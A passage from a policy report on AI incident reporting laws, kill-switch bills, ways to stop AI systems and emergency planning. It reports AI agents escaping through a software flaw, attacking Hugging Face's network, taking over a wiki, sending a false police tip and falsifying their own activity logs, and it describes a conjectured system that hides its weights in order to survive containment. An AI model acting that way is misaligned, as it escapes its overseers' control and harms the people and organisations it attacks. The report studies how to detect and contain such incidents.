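| 72 hours | 22 July | 23 July |
| 5 days | 24 July | 25 July |
| 15 days | 3 August | 4 August |

Even under China's four-hour limit, the report would have come six days after the intrusion ended. A reporting deadline starts only when someone notices the incident, so a shorter one can't compensate for slow detection. A law meant to help authorities intervene during an incident also has to require developers to monitor their agents well enough to notice it in time.

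A prompt report can still protect other people. The agents had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, and an authority that knew about the flaw could have warned other organisations running the same software. Investigators would also have learned from a report on 20 July, a day before OpenAI's public announcement, that a malfunctioning test was responsible and not a criminal gang.

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July came sooner than most of these deadlines would have required. It was made to the public rather than to a named authority, but a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had also communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, according to KQED.

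### Did any law require a report?

California's Office of Emergency Services, the responsible office, concluded that no report was due. Jonathan Snow of that office said at a hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had been killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could have applied.

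In July, Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* compared the incident with California's conditions for mandatory reporting. They thought that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but that the public evidence didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for evaluations designed to test deception arguably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed this one to test hacking. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident had to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the incident was arguably not reportable in California, or under the laws of New York and Illinois, which use the same definition.

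The case for reporting grew stronger in late August, more than two weeks after Snow spoke, when METR and Redwood Research published findings that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. That looks much more like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The catastrophic-risk condition is still open to argument, but a coordinated cyberattack by hundreds of agents without human direction resembles one of the dangers the law lists. California would have good reason to reconsider the question.

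Legal experts also disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident, which the company disclosed to the AI Office. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that it was reportable, but that similar incidents in future may not be. Others dispute whether the Act applies, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. One difficulty is that the attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype.

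New York's law was not yet in force. The British bill and China's rules would have placed the main duty on Hugging Face, as the network's operator, but only if they covered the company.

OpenAI's later filings suggest that developers don't know where the European threshold lies either. The company filed a serious incident report about the German wiki that its agents had taken over. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) notes that the episode fits none of the four results in the Act's definition very well. But a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report about another security incident, known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew of that incident and was in contact with the company.

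### What an authority can do with a report

The EU's authorities have the strongest powers. Once a report arrives under Article 73, the national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a dangerous product off the market. It must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. The developer must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later search for causes. In an emergency, fixing a fault could conflict with preserving the evidence, so engineers should save a copy of the system and its logs before they change anything.

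The AI Office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and, if necessary, require them to restrict or withdraw a model. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In October the Commission revealed that the office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their summer incidents. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the office did so because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

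California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports and allows it to pass them to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government, but doesn't give it the power to stop a model. A report need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. Arnold and Llerena argue that this is too little, and want reports to cover how the company detected the problem, how long it took to contain, whether there had been earlier warnings and whether any harm was continuing. They also recommend giving agencies investigative powers, because officials often won't know what to ask until after an event.

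New York can go somewhat further. Its office may make rules and consider requiring more information after an incident. It may also share developers' summaries of internal risk assessments with other government bodies. California's provision on sharing mentions only incident reports and reports from employees, which is a significant omission because the summaries may contain the earliest evidence about models that the public has never used.

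Both states can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report, and New York can fine it up to $3 million for each later violation. These fines are small for companies of this size. Public embarrassment may be a stronger incentive, but only if the failure becomes known.

### Do affected people and the public find out?

Article 73 of the EU AI Act contains no duty to inform the people harmed or the public. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Other laws may require some disclosure. California requires companies to disclose certain data breaches, and EU data protection law requires an organisation to tell people when a breach of their personal data puts them at high risk. A British bill would require data centres and some IT suppliers to notify customers whom an incident is likely to affect.

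None of the American AI laws would have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face whose agents had attacked it, or Anthropic to tell Philadelphia police about the false tip. A simple rule could fix this by requiring developers to tell the victim as soon as they discover that their system has entered someone's network or sent false information to a public body. The victim needs the facts more urgently than a state office does, and a private warning doesn't reveal trade secrets to competitors.

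Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where they and developers can do so confidentially. The moderators of a wiki overrun by AI agents could use it, for example. The state must review developers' reports but may ignore the public's. SB 53 protects certain employees who raise concerns, but not outside firms that evaluate models, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

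### Confidentiality, over-reporting and liability

The case for confidentiality is that companies will tell an authority more if rivals and attackers can't read their reports. A report may describe an unrepaired security flaw, and publishing it too soon could cause another incident. But publication lets outsiders investigate, and they are often good at working out what went wrong. Arnold and Llerena observe that researchers, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, quickly identified important questions about the July intrusion because the company had made it public. Delaying publication would largely address both concerns. An authority could keep technical details secret until the developer has repaired the flaw, then publish an account that names the company and explains the cause.

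Lower reporting thresholds would produce more reports for officials to assess. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) says that a group of experts advising California's governor warned that "adverse events" are hard to define and that governments may lack the resources to monitor reports. If 20 developers each sent 50 reports a month, and each report took three hours to assess, the work would take 3,000 hours a month, enough for about 20 full-time staff. A small office would fall behind, and a serious report could go unread among trivial ones.

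Arnold and Llerena propose asking for less information about more events. A developer would send a brief notice of any unexpected and dangerous behaviour or security failure, and a detailed account only for the worst cases or when officials request one. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports. Hennis points out that the EU's Code already requires developers to take "near misses" into account when they reassess risks internally, though they need not report each one. Near misses are likely to provide the most useful warnings, because if a law requires reports only after 50 deaths, the government will mostly have learned of those disasters from the news already.

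A report can become evidence against the company that files it. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but the company can still be fined or sued over the incident itself. While reporting remains voluntary, companies that disclose incidents also attract more scrutiny than those that don't. The AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after they published accounts of their incidents, but it might not have questioned a developer that had kept quiet.

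One way to encourage prompt reporting is to offer leniency. China's rules allow authorities to reduce or waive penalties for an operator that took reasonable precautions, handled the incident properly and reported it on time. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime. The same exceptions would suit AI. A developer that reports a near miss should face little risk of punishment for it, but leniency shouldn't stop anyone injured by an AI system from claiming compensation.

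### Published totals and planned changes

No authority appears to have published how many incident reports it received under these AI laws in 2026. California's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, and Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists none filed so far. New York's first annual report is due in 2028. The European Commission has confirmed individual filings, such as the one about the wiki, but has not given a total.

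California's figure will be hard to interpret. The law requires the state to anonymise and combine the information, and because it covers so few companies, the state may have to leave out most details to avoid identifying them. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that serious incidents fell below the reporting threshold, or that companies failed to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state's report would be more useful if it also counted incidents below the threshold that developers asked about or disclosed voluntarily.

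Pressure to change the law is growing. In August OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier and stricter Californian bill, asked the state to expand SB 53's safeguards (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of the earlier bill (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

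The definition of a critical safety incident is the obvious first thing to change. SB 53 requires an annual review, but only of the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. Unless lawmakers widen that review or change the definition themselves, an intrusion like July's could happen again in 2027 and the state could again conclude that nobody had to report it.

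## Stopping a system and keeping services running

California's emergency office can receive a report about a dangerous model but can't order anyone to switch it off. Usually the deployer's engineers, the developer or the company that runs the computers can do that. They also have to consider which other services will stop. For example, if a hospital shuts down a faulty scheduling agent overnight, patients will still arrive for their appointments in the morning.

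### Six ways to stop a system

These are the main options, from mildest to most drastic. The times are rough estimates for an organisation that has prepared.

| Option | Who can do it | How fast | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel one action | The operator | Seconds, if the action is still pending | Usually nothing |
| Remove permissions | The deployer's administrators | Minutes, if they know every account the system uses | Other programs that share those accounts |
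| Return to an earlier version | The deployer's engineers, or the developer if it hosts the model | Minutes to hours | Features and repairs added since |
| Suspend the service | The deployer | Minutes to give the order, longer to clear unfinished work | Everything that relies on the service |
| Withdraw the model everywhere | The developer, sometimes under a government order | Hours | Every customer's use of that model |
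| Cut computing power | The cloud company or data centre operator | Minutes to hours | Everything else on the same machines |

Removing permissions is often the best first response to a misbehaving agent, because investigators can keep studying the agent after it can no longer do harm. But administrators can remove only the access they know about. An agent may have opened extra accounts or started subagents with their own accounts. Many online services also issue temporary passes that keep working for an hour or so after someone disables the account behind them.

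Going back to an earlier version helps only if an update introduced the fault and the old software still works with current data. Suspending a service can leave unfinished work that causes problems. When Waymo stopped taking passengers in San Francisco, its stalled cars stayed on the streets.

Disconnecting a data centre from the grid doesn't switch it off, because it has batteries and diesel generators. To cut an AI system's computing power, the operator has to shut down the machines, which may also handle a hospital's records or a bank's payments. Even then, an agent already running on another cloud company's machines would carry on.

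Staff should choose the mildest option that they are confident will stop the harm. If they don't yet know the cause, a broader stop is usually safer, provided the service can withstand the interruption. They can restore a suspended service gradually as they learn more, but some harms can't be undone, such as an agent publishing patient records.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital lost control of the software that sent its share orders to the market. The software was ordinary automation, not AI, but the case is the best-documented example of a company that had no procedure for stopping a fast system. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

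A technician had copied new code to seven of eight servers and missed the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., customers' orders triggered the old function, which kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders were filled. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

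Knight had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified the error, but nobody had set them up as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After it opened, senior employees saw a large position building up in one account, but their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

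The technicians then searched for the fault while the software kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, an average of almost $2.5 million per second. At that average rate, an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the trading within about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies used by another trading group.

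### Trading limits and market-wide halts

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required such limits. Brokers must block orders before they reach the market if the orders would exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit, have an obviously wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. In its own reviews, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order software itself malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

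Exchanges also halt the whole market when prices fall too far. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, drops 7% below the previous day's close, all American stock exchanges normally pause trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall brings a second pause, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Exchanges halted trading under these rules four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Separate rules pause trading in a single share if its price moves too sharply.

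A market-wide halt would not have saved Knight, because its trades pushed some shares up and others down without causing a general crash. Limits at each firm catch one faulty system, while a market-wide halt gives people time to think when many systems, each within its own limits, are together making things worse.

A company could copy both for its AI agents by capping each agent's activity and automatically pausing every agent if unusual activity spreads across all of them. This works best for agents that move money or send all their actions through one gateway. The comparison with trading doesn't hold for other agents. Share orders pass through a small number of exchanges, but AI agents act through many websites and private networks that no single body can pause. Software can calculate the size of a trade but has no simple way to measure the harm from a false police tip. Exchanges can cancel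 some plainly mistaken trades afterwards. They can also close for 15 minutes without endangering anyone, but an ambulance service can't.

Knight's software also did nothing to conceal its activity, but OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own activity logs in July 2026. A stop control for AI therefore has to be somewhere the agent can't reach.

### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

In one clear case, a government forced the worldwide withdrawal of a leading AI model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for general use three days earlier (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026).

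The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that it did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic said it had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying. According to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), the company had done so by late that evening, so the withdrawal took less than seven hours.

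Users lost both models without warning but could still use Anthropic's others. A business that had built a product on Fable 5 had to switch to another model or wait. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review of its national security concerns, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Users had gone without the models for almost three weeks.

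Nobody appears to have published a count of the services that failed. The number may be small, because few essential services could have come to depend on a model in three days. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would be far more disruptive.

Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. It said that the letter gave no details, that officials had provided only verbal evidence, and that the technique revealed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this account, and officials may have had evidence they didn't share. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law with a fair and transparent process.

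The case shows that a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers in an evening. It provides little evidence about stopping a model that is resisting control, because the government's apparent concern was that people would misuse Fable 5.

### Powers to stop AI in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act requires a stop function in high-risk systems and also lets national authorities act against a system that is already in use. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a system dangerous and in breach of the Act can order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal prevents further supply, while a recall also takes the system out of use where customers already have it. The company must comply within 15 working days, or sooner if the authority requires it. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. Article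 82 allows similar action against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

These powers resemble those for defective toys or machinery. Three weeks may be reasonable for a hospital to replace a poor diagnostic tool, but it is far too long for an agent that is attacking a network. In that case, authorities would depend on the deployer or developer to act first.

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024. SB 1047, a bill on the most expensive AI models, would have required developers to be able to promptly stop the training and operation of every copy they controlled, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a way to cut off customers who were training or running such models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He argued that regulating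 models by their size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models in risky settings might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which California passed the following year, does not require a shutdown capability.

### Shutdown bills in the United States and Britain

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, members of the US House of Representatives produced two bills that would let the government stop a model. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

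The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, more than 14 times the daily revenue from a model that just meets the $500 million threshold.

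The other bill, U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk in nearly the same way as California's SB 53, so the risk from a faulty dispatch system that might kill ten people would be too small to count.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (Sobel, 2026). He told the Commons that the country lacked the ability "to pull the plug" in an AI emergency, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026).

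| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could order a stop | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of State |
| What they could stop | The most powerful AI systems | A frontier model, wholly or for particular users or uses | AI systems in data centres, or whole data centres |
| How companies must prepare | Keep a working way to slow, suspend or shut down | Large developers plan their response to critical incidents | Data centres install the equipment and hold regular exercises |
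| Main protection against misuse | Steps that match the severity of the incident | Written reasons, time limits, a hearing and court review | A report to Parliament within seven days; the High Court can award compensation over enforcement action |

Lieu's office presents the kill switch as an answer to the attack on Hugging Face and the trouble over Anthropic's models, but neither case shows that a developer lacked one. OpenAI's main failure was that it didn't notice its agents for 11 days, and Anthropic switched off its models in an evening. The stronger argument for the bill is that shutdown may become harder as customers build agents into more services and agents learn to work around restrictions. It makes sense to require and test a kill switch before that happens.

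The British government has rejected a kill switch for dangerous AI. It argued that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which reproduces a BBC report. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, called them a "vital safety net" against a runaway system.

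The government's point is good if the danger comes from a model running abroad, but weaker if the model is running in a British data centre or controlling a British water network, where switching it off locally could stop the harm. Ministers have not ruled out all new powers. In September they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). The government's own amendment in October focused on learning how AI security incidents happen (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

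### Why nobody can recall an openly released model

All these powers work best on a model that runs on its developer's own servers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, which anyone with suitable computers can download and run without contacting the developer again. The developer can delete the original files and stop offering updates, but it has no control over downloaded copies. Users can also modify a copy, rename it and pass it on.

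Even an unauthorised release is hard to reverse. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone leaked them within about a week. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies kept circulating.

The FRONTIER Act would extend an emergency order to modified versions of a model, but the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would probably not reach a stranger running a copy in another country. Authorities can still ask hosting sites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running the model. This works better against a very large model, which needs expensive equipment, than against one that fits on a laptop.

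If a deployer runs its own copy of a model, neither a distant supplier nor a foreign government can switch it off. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, warned in a Lords debate on 16 June that Britain would lose access to American models again and argued for a British one. The debate took place four days after the Anthropic order. But a hospital that runs its own copy is also responsible for stopping it, and that copy will keep running even if the developer finds a fault and withdraws the original.

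### Writing a fallback plan

A fallback is the manual or simpler way of running a service when its AI system is off. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warned that government shutdown orders could make it harder for businesses to keep operating. A deployer needs a fallback anyway, because its supplier could also go bankrupt or suffer a power cut. For a water company that uses AI to schedule its pumps, the plan might have these steps:

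1. List everything that depends on the AI system, including billing and maintenance software that uses its data. Write down how long each can wait.
2. Choose a fallback for each, such as fixed pumping schedules or manual control. A second AI model is a poor choice if it comes from the same supplier or runs in the same data centre.
3. Keep what the fallback needs where staff can reach it when the network is down, including recent data, printed instructions, keys and phone numbers.
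4. Name the people who may stop the system at any hour, with deputies, and describe the signs that justify it.
5. Set the order of the shutdown, so that staff put the pumps into a safe state and save the logs before they disconnect the software.
6. Decide which customers come first if the fallback can't do everything. Hospitals might keep full pressure while car washes close.
7. State who can approve a restart and what they must check, then restore one area before the rest.

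The fallback has to start before the service fails:

time to stop the AI system + time to start the fallback < time the service can cope without either

Suppose a water company can switch off its AI system in seconds, and its reservoirs hold six hours of water. Calling in staff takes two hours. Two crews then need three hours to switch 18 pumping stations to manual control, at 20 minutes each. They finish after five hours, an hour before the reservoirs run dry. On a Sunday night, when calling in staff takes four hours, they would finish an hour too late. Four crews could finish in five hours and 40 minutes that night. The company could also keep more water in reserve, or keep some stations on manual control all the time.

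### Rehearsing the plan

A written plan will contain mistakes that only a rehearsal reveals, such as a phone number that has changed or a password stored on the system that staff have just switched off. Staff who rarely do the work by hand may also be slower than the plan assumes. The company can make the rehearsals harder as it gains confidence:

1. The people named in the plan talk through a failure around a table.
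2. Staff run the fallback on paper beside the live system and compare the results.
3. They switch off the AI at one site during a quiet period, with someone ready to restore it.
4. They repeat the exercise at night without notice, and with a key person unavailable.

Observers should time each stage and count any work that staff lose or do twice. The exercise should also include the restart. The nuclear guidance on manual actions makes clear that one success is weak evidence, so different shifts need to repeat the exercise. Everyone should practise again after a major change to the system.

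Rehearsals can themselves cause failures. In October 2011 Knight Capital used test data in a weekend disaster exercise. One trading desk was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders, and the much larger failure followed ten months later. Every exercise should end with a check that the live service is using live data again.

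### Stopping too soon or too late

A manager who receives a warning rarely knows whether it is real. If stopping would certainly end the harm, a simple rule is to stop when:

probability that the warning is right × harm from waiting > harm from stopping

Suppose pausing a payments system for an hour would cost £50,000 in delays, and leaving a faulty one running for that hour would lose £1 million. The manager should stop it if the chance of a fault is above 5%. A fallback that cuts the cost of a pause to £10,000 lowers that threshold to 1%. A good fallback therefore lets people stop a system earlier and on weaker evidence, as well as keeping the service going.

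The choice is harder when lives are at risk either way. If an ambulance control room switches off its AI during a busy evening, calls may queue and people may die, even if the warning was right. A partial stop may be best, such as keeping the AI's transcripts but ignoring its rankings, or stopping it from recommending that calls be closed.

Fear of blame also affects these decisions. Managers tend to wait too long to stop a system, because everyone would see the disruption but not the accident it might have prevented. Government officials tend to order a shutdown too soon, because the disruption falls mostly on the company and its customers, while the officials will be blamed for inaction if the model later causes a disaster.

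Wrongful government orders therefore need quick correction. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order could last up to 45 days, and courts generally couldn't review it until the Secretary had replaced it with a final one. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, but the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. These limits are better than none, but the June order against Anthropic had no such process and still ended in less than half the time a provisional order could last. A hearing within a few days would be fairer and still let the government stop a dangerous model immediately.

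Narrower orders would also do less damage. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict particular users or uses, which might be enough if, for example, only a model's hacking abilities were dangerous. But a narrow order is useful only if the developer has already built the controls to carry it out. In June, an order that applied only to foreign nationals cut off everyone.

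## Preparing for and managing a public emergency

A water company with a good fallback can handle a failure of its own AI system, but it can't clear the roads for its repair crews, restore the phone network or tell a whole city which rumours are false. A failure that requires this kind of help is a public emergency, and someone with authority across several organisations has to take charge.

### What changes when one company can't cope

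The people managing an emergency may not know what caused it. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that serves American intelligence agencies, warns that finding out why an AI system failed can take weeks. It advises every deployer to decide, before using a system, what to do with the system during those weeks.

Governments also need to know who or what is responsible. RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise four times in which participants advised the US president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports that participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent. For example, a president might threaten to retaliate against China if it were the suspect, but might need its help to find copies of a rogue agent. The safest early measures are those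 that help whatever the cause, such as disconnecting affected systems, running services by hand and saving logs.

When several services fail together, their fallbacks can fail too. A water company's crews can't reach the pumps if the traffic lights are out, and a hospital and a phone company may both rely on the same supplier of generator fuel. These problems can go unnoticed until someone compares the services' plans.

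The public may also not know whom to believe. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, rumours of a cyberattack spread within hours, along with an invented statement attributed to the president of the European Commission. Investigators later traced the blackout to excessive voltage on the grid. AI didn't cause the blackout, but in a future one anyone could use AI to fake an official's voice. Some people would also ask a chatbot what to do, and the chatbot might run on the AI system that had failed.

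### RAND's recommendations

RAND's main study of the problem is Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They found that governments and developers had no common framework for analysing a loss of control, and no clear threshold at which one should trigger an emergency response. Their main recommendations cover three stages:

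| Stage | What developers should do | What governments should do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Improve and standardise the tests that might reveal a dangerous system | Agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it; share information and track computing power |
| Escalation | Write procedures for raising the alarm, and rehearse them regularly | Consider mandatory reporting; protect whistleblowers; coordinate across sectors and countries |
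| Containment | Prepare measures that are fast and flexible, and research better ones | Help to protect model weights from theft; promote a stronger safety culture |

Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and other ordinary security tools may not be enough, and that containment may fail if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

The missing threshold is probably the easiest gap to close. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND's later exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. Without a threshold, the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of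 responding to it.

They also had to rely on FlowGPT's developer to tell them how dangerous the model was. Their government had funded the developer, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake. In the second half of the exercise, a rival released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, and the government lost what influence it had.

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria for deciding when countries should alert each other to an AI incident. Most involve weighing the harm and how it spreads, but a few events would trigger escalation immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm. These include a developer losing control of its model and a model's weights leaving the developer's systems. OpenAI's agents might have met the first of these conditions in July 2026 if OpenAI had noticed them.

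A city needs a threshold that staff can apply without a technical investigation. For instance, it could call its emergency services together whenever two essential services that share an AI supplier fail within an hour of each other. Some of those meetings would be unnecessary, but they would do little harm.

### When regaining control is costly, and when it is impossible

Gruetzemacher plans responses only for losses of control that people can recover from, and relies on prevention for the rest. The right response depends on whether the system is working against people. In an accidental loss of control, such as trading agents draining a market, disconnecting the systems from each other should end the trouble. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for this that people can reset quickly, like market-wide trading halts. An adversarial system adapts to whatever people do, so officials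 should escalate step by step and keep each restriction until they have verified that the threat is gone.

Gruetzemacher then sorts incidents into three classes by how much disruption they justify:

| Class | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no major restrictions on infrastructure | Automatic shutdowns and speed limits | Closer monitoring; isolating the system |
| 1: major restrictions | Emergency shutdowns by regulators; splitting national networks | Cutting off computing power and network connections |
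| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Switching off power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

As a rough rule, officials should use a class of measures only when the incident threatens to do about as much damage as the measures themselves. If disconnecting a region's networks for a day would cost £2 billion, officials should not do it over a fault likely to cost £50 million. Class 2 measures could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, and Gruetzemacher would reserve them for an imminent threat to humanity's control of its future.

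Containing a system doesn't necessarily remove it. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that has hidden pieces of its weights on home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when restrictions are lifted. This scenario is conjecture, but simple faults can also persist after containment. If a city reconnects its traffic lights before removing a faulty update, they will fail again.

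For the impossible cases, Gruetzemacher proposes physical limits that even a far more intelligent system couldn't get around by persuasion or hacking. Robots could have a hardware check that stops them working unless equipment under human control regularly renews their authorisation. Power stations could keep a manual shutdown that no cyberattack can bypass, and require two people to be physically present for a restart.

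The framework doesn't cover how to detect an incident and verify what it is, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges. This is a serious gap because officials have to know whether a system is adversarial before they can choose a column of the table, and RAND's exercises suggest that they often won't know. A sensible compromise is to begin with measures that are easy to reverse and keep them in place until someone has ruled out an adversary.

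Gruetzemacher also wants circuit-breakers to disconnect systems by default if the circuit-breakers are compromised. This is safe for a trading agent, but an ambulance service can safely lose its system only if staff can take over at once.

### China's emergency plan

China has gone furthest in including AI in its emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need mass monitoring and prevention, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

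The detail is in guidelines for generative AI services, which a national standards committee, TC260, issued in September 2025. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and follow the four phases of China's general emergency law:

1. Prevention and preparedness: the company invests in safeguards and plans before anything goes wrong.
2. Monitoring and early warning: it watches continuously, preferably with automatic checks on what goes into and comes out of the model.
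3. Response and rescue: it acts quickly on the emergency it has identified.
4. Recovery and reconstruction: it restores the service and reviews how well it responded.

The guidelines cover incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. But they are written for companies that provide generative AI, so they give a mayor or a hospital little help. Zhang and colleagues judge that China's current measures mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that its preparations for catastrophe remain underdeveloped. There appears to be no public account of Chinese authorities activating the national plan over an AI incident, so nobody outside the government can say how well it would work.

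Zhang and colleagues want China to make developers test for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to safeguards for each level of danger. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. These requirements would strengthen the first two phases but do much less for a city already in the third.

### Plans in the United States, Britain, the EU and Australia

In February 2026, The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* described China as the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. This slightly overstates what China has, which is a general plan that mentions AI, but the other governments have published less.

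| | Who would lead | AI-specific emergency plan | Exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CISA and the FBI for a cyberattack; no clear lead for other AI emergencies | None; a voluntary playbook for sharing information dates from January 2025 | Two by CISA with industry in 2024; several by think tanks |
| Britain | The Cabinet Office coordinates, with a lead department for each type of emergency | None published | The AI Security Institute helped to develop RAND's European exercises |
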